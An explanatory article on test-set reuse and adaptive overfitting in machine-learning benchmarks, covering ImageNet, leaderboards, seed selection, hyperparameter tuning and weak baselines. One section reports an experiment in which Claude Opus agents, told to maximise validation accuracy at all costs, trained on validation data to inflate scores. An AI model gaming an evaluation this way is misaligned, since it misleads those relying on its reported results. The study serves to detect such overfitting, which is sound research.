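The margins above are calculated as if each model were a separate chance to score well by luck. A thousand copies of one network would provide only one such chance, and real models are quite similar to each other. Mania and colleagues took 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht's team had tested and measured how often each pair was either both right or both wrong. Pairs agreed in this way on an average of 85% of the images, whereas models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would agree on only 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

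If one model's test score is close to its population accuracy, the score of a second model that agrees with it on nearly every image is likely to be close too. Mania and colleagues used this to calculate how many models, fixed in advance, researchers could test on ImageNet while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's population accuracy with 95% probability. When they ignored similarity, they got 257,397. The simple formula above would allow only about 550, but they used exact probabilities for models with 75.6% accuracy. Accounting for similarity between pairs raised the number about fourfold. They reached 100 million by assuming that every model gets certain easy images right and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest.

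A fourfold increase in the number of models is a modest gain, equivalent to a slightly narrower margin for the same number of models. Arora and Zhang object that the independence assumption behind the larger figure is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues accept that the assumption isn't exactly true of ImageNet models, but argue that these models' shared mistakes on hard images probably make overfitting even harder.

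For adaptive choices, their theorem also requires every model the researcher might have tried to resemble one in a fairly small representative set. They did not establish this for the history of ImageNet, but they found that an automatic search for CIFAR-10 architectures, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, produced mostly very similar networks. Its 20 highest-scoring networks agreed on 97.6% of images on average, compared with about 94% expected from their accuracy alone.

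### Many possible answers

The coin-tossing attack works well on two-class questions because knowing that one answer is wrong reveals the right one. With 1,000 classes, a wrong answer rules out only one class. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with m classes, an analyst who starts with no information about the labels needs at least about m times as many queries to reach a given amount of overfitting.

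Real analysts start with a good model, so Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet using a ResNet-50 that scored 75.1%. They started from the network's confidence in each class and combined the results of 5,200 queries, which raised the test score by 0.42 points. The gain rose to 1.44 points when they attacked only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident, and to 3.0 points when they also considered only the network's top two guesses for each image. This last restriction reduced the choice for each image from 1,000 classes to two, which removed most of the protection that the theorem describes.

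Three points is a small gain from 5,200 queries designed to cause overfitting, but it is three times the lead in the imaginary paper. Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would carry out such an attack by accident. Arora and Zhang think it unclear what the theorem implies for ImageNet, because the theorem concerns an artificial distribution of labels. The number of classes also can't fully explain why overfitting has been limited, since CIFAR-10 has only ten.

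### Short descriptions

A modern network has millions of weights, so counting all possible networks of that size would make M enormous. But training sets the weights from random starting values, without using test scores, and another group can follow the same training instructions, get quite different weights and reach about the same accuracy. The test scores could have influenced only the instructions, which are short. Arora and Zhang therefore measure the length of the instructions in bits. A description of b bits can pick out at most 2^b models, so 2^b replaces M in the bound.

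The length a description needs depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a reader who knows everything about machine learning up to the creation of the test set, and nothing after that. They compare him to Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in an American story. He understands "train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is an old technique, but not "use batch normalisation", a later technique that may owe its popularity to good scores on this test set. The researcher must therefore write out the formula for batch normalisation, which takes about 100 bits.

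For ResNet-152, a 152-layer relative of ResNet-50, they estimated between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether Rip already knows AlexNet, whose makers developed it on an earlier edition of the ImageNet data. One exact score on 50,000 images can carry nearly 16 bits, so the entire recipe takes only as much space as 27 to 66 test scores.

ResNet-152 has a top-5 error of 4.49%, the share of test images whose correct class is not among its five best guesses. From the description lengths, Arora and Zhang calculated upper bounds of 7.39% to 9.49% on its population error. These bounds hold however many times researchers reused the test set, provided that the estimate of what Rip knew is right, but they allow a true error about twice the measured one. The bounds for another network, DenseNet-264, are 8.08% to 10.35%, so they cannot show which of the two is better.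 They rule out the worst case but give little information about differences of a percentage point.

### A test with AI research agents

Researchers can start a fresh copy of an AI agent with no access to what an earlier copy did, whereas they cannot erase a human expert's memory. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test the description-length explanation directly. All their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. For up to several hundred rounds, one agent, the explorer, edited training code, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. Another agent then summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A third, the reproducer, received only this summary, the training data and some starter code, so it could not see the validation set or the explorer's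 code.

The experiment covered eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Wikipedia text for language modelling. Each time the explorer set a new record, a reproducer tried to match it. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, on 38 of 41 occasions. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers that received no summary did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries helped. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 choices that departed from the defaults. A 16-token summary was enough to pass on this strategy without loss, but performance collapsed when the summary was cut to 8 tokens.

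Bertran and colleagues also restricted the information going into the search. After each attempt, the explorer received a single bit showing only whether the model had beaten the best so far, rather than a score. On all eight datasets, its final models did as well as or slightly better on untouched data than those from a search with full scores.

The finite-choice formula also applies directly to the one-bit search. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, the seventh improvement could have come about in about 14 million ways, which gives a margin of 4.7 points with 5,000 validation examples. A sharper calculation for classification tasks gave margins of roughly 0.6 to 2.5 points across datasets and stages, and the actual gaps between validation and untouched data were 0 to 1.9 points.

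If short descriptions prevent overfitting, gains from overfitting should not be reproducible from a short summary. To check this, the team gave explorers the validation examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". On some tasks, the team made cheating even easier by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. Many explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

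This is good evidence that ordinary tuning passes little information from the validation set to the final model, at least when an agent does the tuning. It is weaker evidence about small effects. For a model with 80% accuracy, a 5% tolerance is four points, so a reproducer could miss a one-point gain and still count as a match. The forced overfitting was also much cruder than anything a careful researcher would do.

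Claude, the reproducer, was presumably trained on many years of published work on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so 32 tokens may suffice partly because it already knows the recipes that did well on those test sets. For both benchmarks, Bertran and colleagues made their validation set and their untouched set by splitting the standard test images in half. Any overfitting already built into the field's recipes would raise the scores on both halves, so comparing them would not reveal it. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that the model had memorised validation examples, and recommend repeating the test on data newer than the model.

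### Benchmarks with several criteria

ImageNet has one score and one record to beat. Many language-model benchmarks cover several tasks, and users who care about different tasks will rank the models differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that these differing rankings weaken the Ladder's protection, which depends on new records being rare.

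Suppose three models are submitted one after another and tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. The second model is the best so far for someone who weights the tasks equally, and the third is the best for someone who needs only the second task. Each model sets a record under some weighting, so the organiser has a new result to publish every time. With more tasks, far more models can set such records.

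Allouah and Duchi proved that with any fixed number of criteria, the test set still needs to grow only with log k, as on an ordinary leaderboard. But the required size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number reaches a constant multiple of log k, the test set must grow with √k, and tracking only the best model no longer has an advantage. This is true even if the organiser publishes only the name of an approximately best model.

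They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a "router", which used a random rule to send each question to one of two language models. After 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, they combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. They compared two kinds of feedback. Under scalar feedback, the attacker learned a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Under Pareto feedback, the attacker learned a router's score on every criterion unless some earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

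A false winner is a final router that beats every genuine model on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The table shows how often one occurred in 250 trials per benchmark.

| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
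| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any of the trials. The high rates under scalar feedback show that publishing only records is not enough and that the Ladder's minimum step also matters. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate under scalar feedback fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. Under Pareto feedback it fell only to 66.8%. Larger steps reduced it further, but a large step also hides real progress.

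These were deliberate attacks with thousands of random submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development has the same problem. Developers commonly see task-by-task results, but the reassuring evidence from ImageNet concerns a single score. They write that settling the question would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the resulting gains hold up on fresh data.

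## When does tuning on the test set change which model wins?

Tuning on the test set inflates a model's score, but it puts a worse model on top only if it inflates that model's score more than the better model's, by more than the better model's true lead. How often this happens depends on how much each group tuned, how large the test set is and how close the models are in true performance.

### The best of k tries

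Take a model with a population accuracy of 90% and a test set of 10,000 images. The standard error of its score is 0.3 percentage points. A researcher who trains the model once and reports the result gains nothing on average. If the researcher instead reports the best of 30 configurations that all have a population accuracy of exactly 90%, and their errors are independent, the score will on average be 2.04 standard errors, or about 0.61 points, too high. In general,

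expected score = population accuracy + m(k) × SE

where m(k) is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the expected excess in percentage points for a model with 90% accuracy.

| Tries (k) | m(k) | 10,000 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.82 | 3.7 |

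On 10,000 images, going from one try to 30 adds 0.61 points to the excess, while going from 30 to 200 adds only another 0.21. Comparing a tuned model with an untuned one is therefore much more misleading than comparing two models with somewhat different amounts of tuning.

Suppose model A has a population accuracy of 90.3% and model B 90.0%. If B gets 30 tries on the test set and A gets one, B's best score will average 90.6% and A's score 90.3%, so the worse model will usually win. If both get 30 tries, both best scores rise by about 0.6 points, so the bias cancels and A keeps its expected lead of 0.3 points. Random error can still change the winner. The best of 30 scores has a standard deviation across test sets of about half a standard error, or 0.15 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, so B would still win a little under one time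 in ten.

Tuning two models equally on the test set inflates their scores by the same amount only if both scores have the same standard error. On 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.49 points for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.22 points for one with 95%. Thirty tries each would add 1.0 point to the weaker model's score and 0.45 points to the stronger one's. Equal tuning therefore tends to narrow the gap between models, though it could hardly reverse a 35-point gap like this one.

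Some bias remains even if nobody tunes anything. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting a leaderboard selects for lucky errors, so the top model has probably been overrated even if every entrant was scored only once. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder tended to be whoever had most overestimated the oil.

### Why the real inflation is smaller

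The calculation assumes that the configurations are equally good and that their errors are independent, but neither is usually true. If one learning rate beats the others by five points, it will win on almost any test set, so luck has little effect on the choice.

The configurations are tested on the same images and share many of their mistakes, so their errors are correlated. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected excess shrinks to m(k) × SE × √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

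*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that build models automatically under short time limits, measured the bias from tuning on the test set by logging every candidate's test score. The bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of the limit given by a common formula, SE × √(2 ln k), which ignores the noise that the candidates share.

### Choosing a lucky seed

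Random seeds come closest to meeting the assumption that all candidates are equally good, since there is little reason to expect one seed to be better than another. Wightman and colleagues trained a hundred ResNet-50 networks with different seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The best network should therefore have scored about 0.25 points above the average, and it scored 0.26 above.

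The seed that scored highest on ImageNet-V2 was only average on the original images. Wightman and colleagues had used seed 0 for all their other experiments, including those they used to develop the recipe. The network trained with that seed scored 0.13 points above average on the original images and 0.09 points below average on ImageNet-V2, where the standard deviation was 0.23 points.

Their choice of how much of each test image to give the network shows how tuning with a single seed can pick up noise. For their longest recipe, a wider crop raised seed 0's score by 0.24 points over the standard crop. Across ten seeds, the average gain was only 0.06 points, and they concluded that the wider crop was not statistically better.

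Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but the worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. He notes that many computer vision researchers would accept a difference of that size as a publishable improvement. The variation persisted in 500 runs of twice the length, where accuracy stopped rising well before the end but scores still ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%.

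Picard also tried 50 seeds on ImageNet with each of three pretrained networks, and found gaps of 0.4 to 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds. These runs probably understate the variation, because all the runs of a network started from the same weights except in the last layer. The CIFAR-10 networks, however, were well below the best accuracy at the time, and Picard expects better training to reduce the spread somewhat.

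Picard argues that researchers may scan thousands of seeds without noticing, though few do so on purpose. A change to a model that has no real effect still alters the course of training, so trying it amounts to drawing another seed. Major vision conferences together receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers tend to favour those with the highest scores.

Picard took the stable spread as a sign that some seeds are intrinsically better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tested this more directly on CIFAR-10 by splitting the test set in two and checking whether the runs that did well on one part also did well on the other. Gains from retraining with new seeds had almost no correlation with gains on unseen data, so when a group publishes its best seed, that seed's higher score is mostly luck.

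This result concerns ordinary accuracy and may not hold for other measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that a small change to an input will not alter a network's answer. On MNIST, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but on Mars Frost the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

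### What happens when every model is tuned on the test set

Real tuning changes more than the seed, and some widely used code does it on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) give several examples in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a programming library, evaluates the network on the scoring images after every epoch and keeps the best version. The developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, did the same on the language benchmark GLUE and reported results on the same examples they had used to choose the best version.

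Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the consequences of tuning on the test set, comparing eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a simplified, one-dimensional counterpart to the MNIST handwritten digits) and three GLUE tasks. The GLUE tasks ask a model to decide whether one text follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

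For each architecture, they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. They pooled the labelled examples and drew a training set at random with replacement, so that some examples appeared more than once and others were left over. They split the leftovers into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. They drew 30 random configurations of the hyperparameters, including the seed, and trained a model with each.
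3. They scored all 30 models on both held-out sets.
4. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set.

The two held-out sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so tuning on either should produce equally good models on average. Any average advantage that the test-tuned models have on the test set is therefore inflation from tuning on it.

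In the table, the "simple prediction" is the best-of-30 excess for independent candidates that all have the benchmark's average accuracy. The second-to-last column shows how many of the eight architectures moved up in the ranking when each was the only one tuned on the test set. The last column shows how many moved up when all eight were tuned on it.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Simple prediction (points) | Measured inflation (points) | Moved up, one test-tuned | Moved up, all test-tuned |
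|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 3.7 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.5 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 4.2 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 2.7 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 1.8 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |

Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but always by well below the simple prediction. The inflation was zero in 48.3% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because the same configuration came first on both held-out sets. To establish an upper limit, Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test examples, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Tuning on the test set achieved less than a tenth of that gain on every benchmark.

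The validation-tuned CIFAR-10 models averaged 86.16% on CIFAR-10.1, the replacement test set that Recht and colleagues built, and the test-tuned models averaged 86.12%, so the extra accuracy from tuning on the test set had disappeared. Lucky seeds explained only part of the inflation. In a statistical breakdown by hyperparameter, the seed accounted for 16% to 28% of it and the learning rate for 24% to 32%, with the rest spread over the other settings.

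### One tuned rival, or all of them

When each model alone was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, this displaced the leader. On RTE, for example, RoBERTa led a small version of DeBERTa, another language model, by 73.6% to 73.1% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning only DeBERTa on the test set raised its score to 74.7% and put it first. When both were tuned on the test set, RoBERTa scored 74.9% and kept its lead.

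When all eight architectures were tuned on the test set, the top model stayed the same on every benchmark. Only 2 of the 40 results overtook a rival's, each moving up one place. On CoLA, XLNet had led DistilBERT by 0.14 points, but test-tuning added 0.20 points to XLNet's score and 0.69 to DistilBERT's, which put DistilBERT ahead. The bias did not cancel even though both models had the same search. But XLNet's original lead was too small to show with confidence which model was better, because each model's score varied by 0.8 to 0.9 points from run to run.

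These rankings use averages over 30 runs, but few published comparisons have that many. Within a single run, switching all eight models from validation-tuning to test-tuning reversed an average of 1.0 of the 28 pairs on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on MRPC, with the other benchmarks in between. Two validation-tuned runs on different random splits disagreed on more pairs, from 2.5 to 7.2. For a researcher with one run, the split and the seed therefore affect the ranking more than test-tuning does, as long as the competing models are tuned in the same way.

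Fregonara and colleagues make a similar comparison for the scores themselves. In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and they conclude that it is about as severe as ordinary experimental noise. Inflation of this size can still bias the comparison if only one model was tuned on the test set. It always favours that model and remains however many runs are averaged, unlike noise, which can favour either model and shrinks with more runs. Part of the variation between runs also comes from the choice of test examples, and this part partly cancels when models are compared on the same examples.

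The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about rankings, as the team acknowledges, because most of the models were too far apart for an inflation of 0.1 or 0.2 points to reorder them. Even when a model was unfairly given the advantage of being the only one tuned on the test set, just one moved up, a VGG network that had trailed a ResNet by 0.03 points. The evidence that shared test-tuning preserves rankings therefore rests on the other four benchmarks, which are small. Larger test sets should reduce the inflation, but researchers who use large benchmarks also argue over smaller differences.

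The experiment also gave every architecture the same 30 tries, so it does not show what happens when one group tries 200 configurations and another tries five. Simple arithmetic gives an upper estimate of how much luck contributed to the imaginary paper's one-point lead on 50,000 ImageNet images. If the group had tried 200 equally good configurations of its own model and one of the baseline, luck would account for about half a point, on top of any real gain from a better recipe.

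The team used only random search, which picks each configuration without using earlier scores. They chose it because it matches the published cases of test-tuning they had found, and they warn that more adaptive methods could inflate scores more. They do not recommend test-tuning, but argue that researchers who disclose it can still make meaningful comparisons with others who have done the same.

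### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Many tuning programs use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose what to try next. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared it with random search on 64 mostly tabular datasets. Each search tried 250 combinations of learning algorithm and settings, and they ran each search 100 times per dataset. The searches used a validation set, but the problem is the same as with test-tuning, since the study compares a score on data that guided the choice with a score on data that did not.

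The team separated two sources of inflation. Picking the best of many tries inflates the winner's score in both random and Bayesian search. To detect any further effect, they measured how much the validation score overstated accuracy on untouched data, on average, across all the configurations a search proposed, not just the winners. In a random search, this average should stay near zero throughout. If it rises during a Bayesian search, the search is fitting quirks of the validation set.

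It rose significantly on 41 of the 48 classification datasets, but on only 3 of the 16 regression datasets. On a census dataset with 500 validation examples, late proposals were overrated by about 0.8 points on average before selection, and the selected configuration was overrated by 2.2 points.

More validation data reduced inflation more for random search than for Bayesian search. On the same census data, with 100 validation examples, the winner of a Bayesian search was overrated 1.1 times as much as the winner of a random search. With 5,000 examples, it was overrated 3.3 times as much, though total inflation still fell as the validation set grew. So giving two models the same number of tries does not guarantee equal inflation if one group uses random search and the other uses a method that learns from earlier scores, as researchers do when they tune by hand.

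An inflated score does not necessarily mean a bad choice. Schröder and colleagues found that Bayesian search still produced better models than random search. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call a search overtuned if it replaces a configuration with one that scores better on the validation set but does worse on new data. Suppose a search starts with a configuration whose true error is 12%, moves to one with 10%, and ends with one at 10.4% because its validation score was slightly better. The overtuning is 0.4 percentage points. Dividing this by the 2 points the search had gained at its best gives a relative loss of 0.2. A relative loss of 1 means that the search ended with the same true error it started with.

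Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning had barely improved the model. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress. In about 10%, the search ended with a configuration no better than the default or the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their runs.

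In a closer analysis of one collection, whose datasets had 500 to 5,000 examples, overtuning was less common when there was more data or when the researchers averaged the validation score over several splits. Bayesian search led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the losses were smaller. This is compatible with the results of Schröder and colleagues, since a method can pick a good winner even if it overestimates that winner's score.

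The same analysis also shows that an equal search can inflate the scores of some kinds of model more than others. After 500 random tries each, the gap between validation and test performance was larger for the more flexible methods. The gap for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was about 0.02 larger than for Elastic Net, a simple linear method. This figure pools three performance measures, including accuracy, for which 0.02 would be two percentage points. With datasets this small, a shared tuning budget may therefore favour the flexible method if the methods are compared on the scores used for tuning.

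### A crowded leaderboard

On a public leaderboard, entrants tune their models differently, and the top models often have similar scores. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, examined 22 leaderboards for models that predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic (together abbreviated as ADMET). The test sets are public, so nothing prevents entrants from tuning on them.

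The team, affiliated with the drug-discovery company Receptor.AI, built two versions of its model for each of the 22 leaderboards. It chose the chemical features and hyperparameters for one version by cross-validation on the training data, and deliberately used the test data to choose them for the other. The cross-validated version reached the top three on 2 leaderboards, while the test-tuned version reached the top three on 10 and came first on 5 of those.

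| Property | Honest rank | Test-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance by liver microsomes | 14 | 1 |
| Mutagenicity (Ames test) | 10 | 1 |
| Drug-induced liver injury | 16 | 2 |
| Permeability of intestinal cells (Caco-2) | 7 | 2 |
| Oral bioavailability | 21 | 21 |

Some of these jumps in rank came from modest changes in the score. On the mutagenicity leaderboard, the score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen mutagenic molecule above a non-mutagenic one. Test-tuning raised it from 0.842 to 0.872, and the model passed nine others. On seven of the leaderboards, the model gained no places. For both versions, the team counted the best rank among three stages of tuning, so even the ranks without test-tuning reflect a little selection on the test set.

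Koleiev and colleagues found two cases in which this kind of advantage had probably arisen by accident. Both involved published models by the same developer, listed on the leaderboards as GradientBoost and XGBoost. A wrong function call in their code had reshuffled all the data before tuning, so the validation sets included molecules from the official test sets. After the team corrected the split, GradientBoost fell from first to third for one property, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth for another.

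These cases resemble the unfair comparison in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, in which one model is tuned on the test set and its rivals are not. However, Koleiev and colleagues could not establish how every rival had been tuned. Even by deliberately tuning on the test set, the team reached the top three on only 10 of the 22 leaderboards. MapLight, which uses the same set of chemical features for every property, did so on 17.

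## What do a fixed baseline and a shared recipe correct?

A fixed baseline and a shared recipe guard against crediting a model's architecture with gains that came from its training, an error that is often larger than adaptive overfitting. Reporting the best of 200 equally good configurations on the 50,000 ImageNet images would add about half a point to a model's score, while a newer training recipe can add more than four points to the same architecture. The gain from training also appears on new images, so a fresh test set does not reveal that two models had unequal training.

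### One architecture, several recipes

Wightman and colleagues looked for better ways to train ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. They published three recipes: A1 for the highest accuracy, A2 as a compromise and A3 for quick experiments. In the table, the ImageNet-V2 score for PyTorch's recipe comes from the study that introduced that test set.

| Recipe | Epochs | Images per batch | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) |
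|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 256 | 75.3 | – |
| PyTorch | 90 | 256 | 76.1 | 63.3 |
| A3 | 100 | 2,048 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| A2 | 300 | 2,048 | 79.8 | 67.9 |
| A1 | 600 | 2,048 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

PyTorch's recipe has almost the same settings as the original, but its version of the network moves a downsampling step from one layer to the next, which may explain some of the 0.8-point difference in their results. Wightman and colleagues trained PyTorch's version, so the fair baseline is 76.1%, and A1 improves on it by 4.3 points.

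Much of the change is in the training images. The older recipes crop photographs randomly and mirror half of them. A1 also distorts them, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. It blends some pairs of images and pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. The network therefore hardly ever trains on the same picture twice, and memorising images helps little.

A1 changes the measure of error to suit these blends. The usual measure treats the classes as exclusive, so the ideal answer to a blend of a dog and a car splits the network's confidence between them. A1 treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the right answer for the blend is yes to both. A1 also sets the target for a correct class slightly below certainty, skips some layers at random, and uses an optimiser that works well with large batches.

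No single ingredient accounts for the gain. Longer training explains only part of it, since A3 runs for only 100 epochs, on smaller training images, and still beats PyTorch's recipe by two points. In single-seed tests of A2, returning to the usual measure of error lowered accuracy from 79.85% to 79.18%. Cutting only the learning rate, from 0.005 to 0.002, lowered it to 78.24%. A researcher who adopts the new methods but sets one number badly can lose much of the benefit.

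### Why new images do not reveal the problem

A1's advantage grew from 4.3 points on the original 50,000 images to 5.4 on ImageNet-V2, whereas it should have shrunk if A1 had succeeded only by fitting the original images. The straight line that links old and new scores across the ImageNet models predicts an advantage of 4.8 points on ImageNet-V2, and the standard error of the difference on its 10,000 images is at most about 0.7. The improvement is real in the sense that the network is better at recognising new photographs of this kind.

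When Wightman and colleagues retrained the networks on other image collections, much of A1's advantage over PyTorch's recipe disappeared. A1 scored 86.9% to PyTorch's 86.6% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and 92.7% to 92.5% on a dataset of car models. Both scored 97.9% on a dataset of flowers.

A real improvement can still mislead when the models compared were trained with different recipes. With its older recipe, the deeper ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-50 trained with A1 scored 2.1 and 1.7 points higher. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-152 with A1 as well, it scored 82.0% and 70.6%, ahead of ResNet-50 on both test sets. Someone who saw only the first comparison might conclude that the smaller architecture was better, and the new images in ImageNet-V2 would seem to confirm it.

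In the imaginary paper, too, retraining the 80% baseline with a newer recipe might add more than the new model's one-point lead.

### Copied baselines in metric learning

In some fields, weak baselines have made methods appear to improve for years. Papers on metric learning, which places similar images close together, often claimed more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the poor baseline scores to a 2016 paper. Its implementation of the contrastive loss used only a small fraction of the available image pairs, and its implementation of another old method, the triplet loss, set an important threshold to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

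The newer methods had other advantages. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet-50, while competing methods used an older network, GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird dataset CUB200, ResNet-50 already scored 7.6 points higher than GoogleNet (48.7% versus 41.1%). The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training. Its developers noted that this added two points on CUB200, but the paper didn't mention the freezing.

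Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same pretrained network, image distortions, batch size and optimiser. For each method, they used 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation to search for the best settings of the training objective, scoring each round by four-fold cross-validation on the training classes. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings. The table shows, for five of the methods, the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

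| Method | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss scored highest of all 14 methods on the bird dataset. On the other two, the best newer method beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points. The newer methods therefore brought some improvement, but far less than the papers had claimed.

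Most of the earlier papers had no validation set and reported the best test score a model reached during training. The experiment corrected this along with poorly implemented baselines and unequal networks, so it can't show exactly how much of the shrinkage came from each correction. But inflation from the test set is unlikely to explain a doubling of accuracy. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on the test set never added more than 2.8 points on average, even with about 500 test examples. Poor baselines and unequal networks are a much better explanation for gains of this size.

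### Recommender systems and the limits of significance tests

A recommender system uses past ratings or purchases to predict what a user will like. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) re-examined five years of results on MovieLens 10M, a standard collection of film ratings. The measure is root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better.

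Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, an old method that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. The three researchers set it up carefully, with longer lists, and got 0.7633. The best new method proposed from 2013 to 2017 had an error of 0.7634. Together, the new methods from those years had lowered the best error by about 0.018, whereas a better set-up lowered the old method's error by 0.056. Adding refinements already known from about a decade earlier, such as the time of each rating, reduced the old method's error further, to 0.7485.

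Many of the earlier papers had reported standard deviations, and their improvements were statistically significant. One reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for its Bayesian matrix factorisation result. Rendle and colleagues explain that this measures how much the score varies within one set-up, not whether the set-up is good. A badly configured baseline can give almost the same poor score every time. They also warn that publishing a baseline's code and searching over its settings don't guarantee a good result, because the search may leave out something that an experienced user would adjust without thinking.

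They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that ended in 2009. Competitors had an incentive to improve old methods because entries were judged only on their error. During the contest, they lowered the published error of plain matrix factorisation from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on the same held-out ratings, about as much as the leading entry improved between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. A researcher who wants to publish a new method lacks this incentive to improve the older methods it is compared with.

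The problem extended well beyond one dataset. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, identified 26 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommending items, and could get 12 of the methods running. They tested each new method with its paper's data, measures and published settings, and compared it with older methods, trying 50 configurations of each older method. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had chosen, outperformed 8 of the 12. When the comparison also included well-established linear models, only one neural method clearly outperformed the older ones, and only on one dataset.

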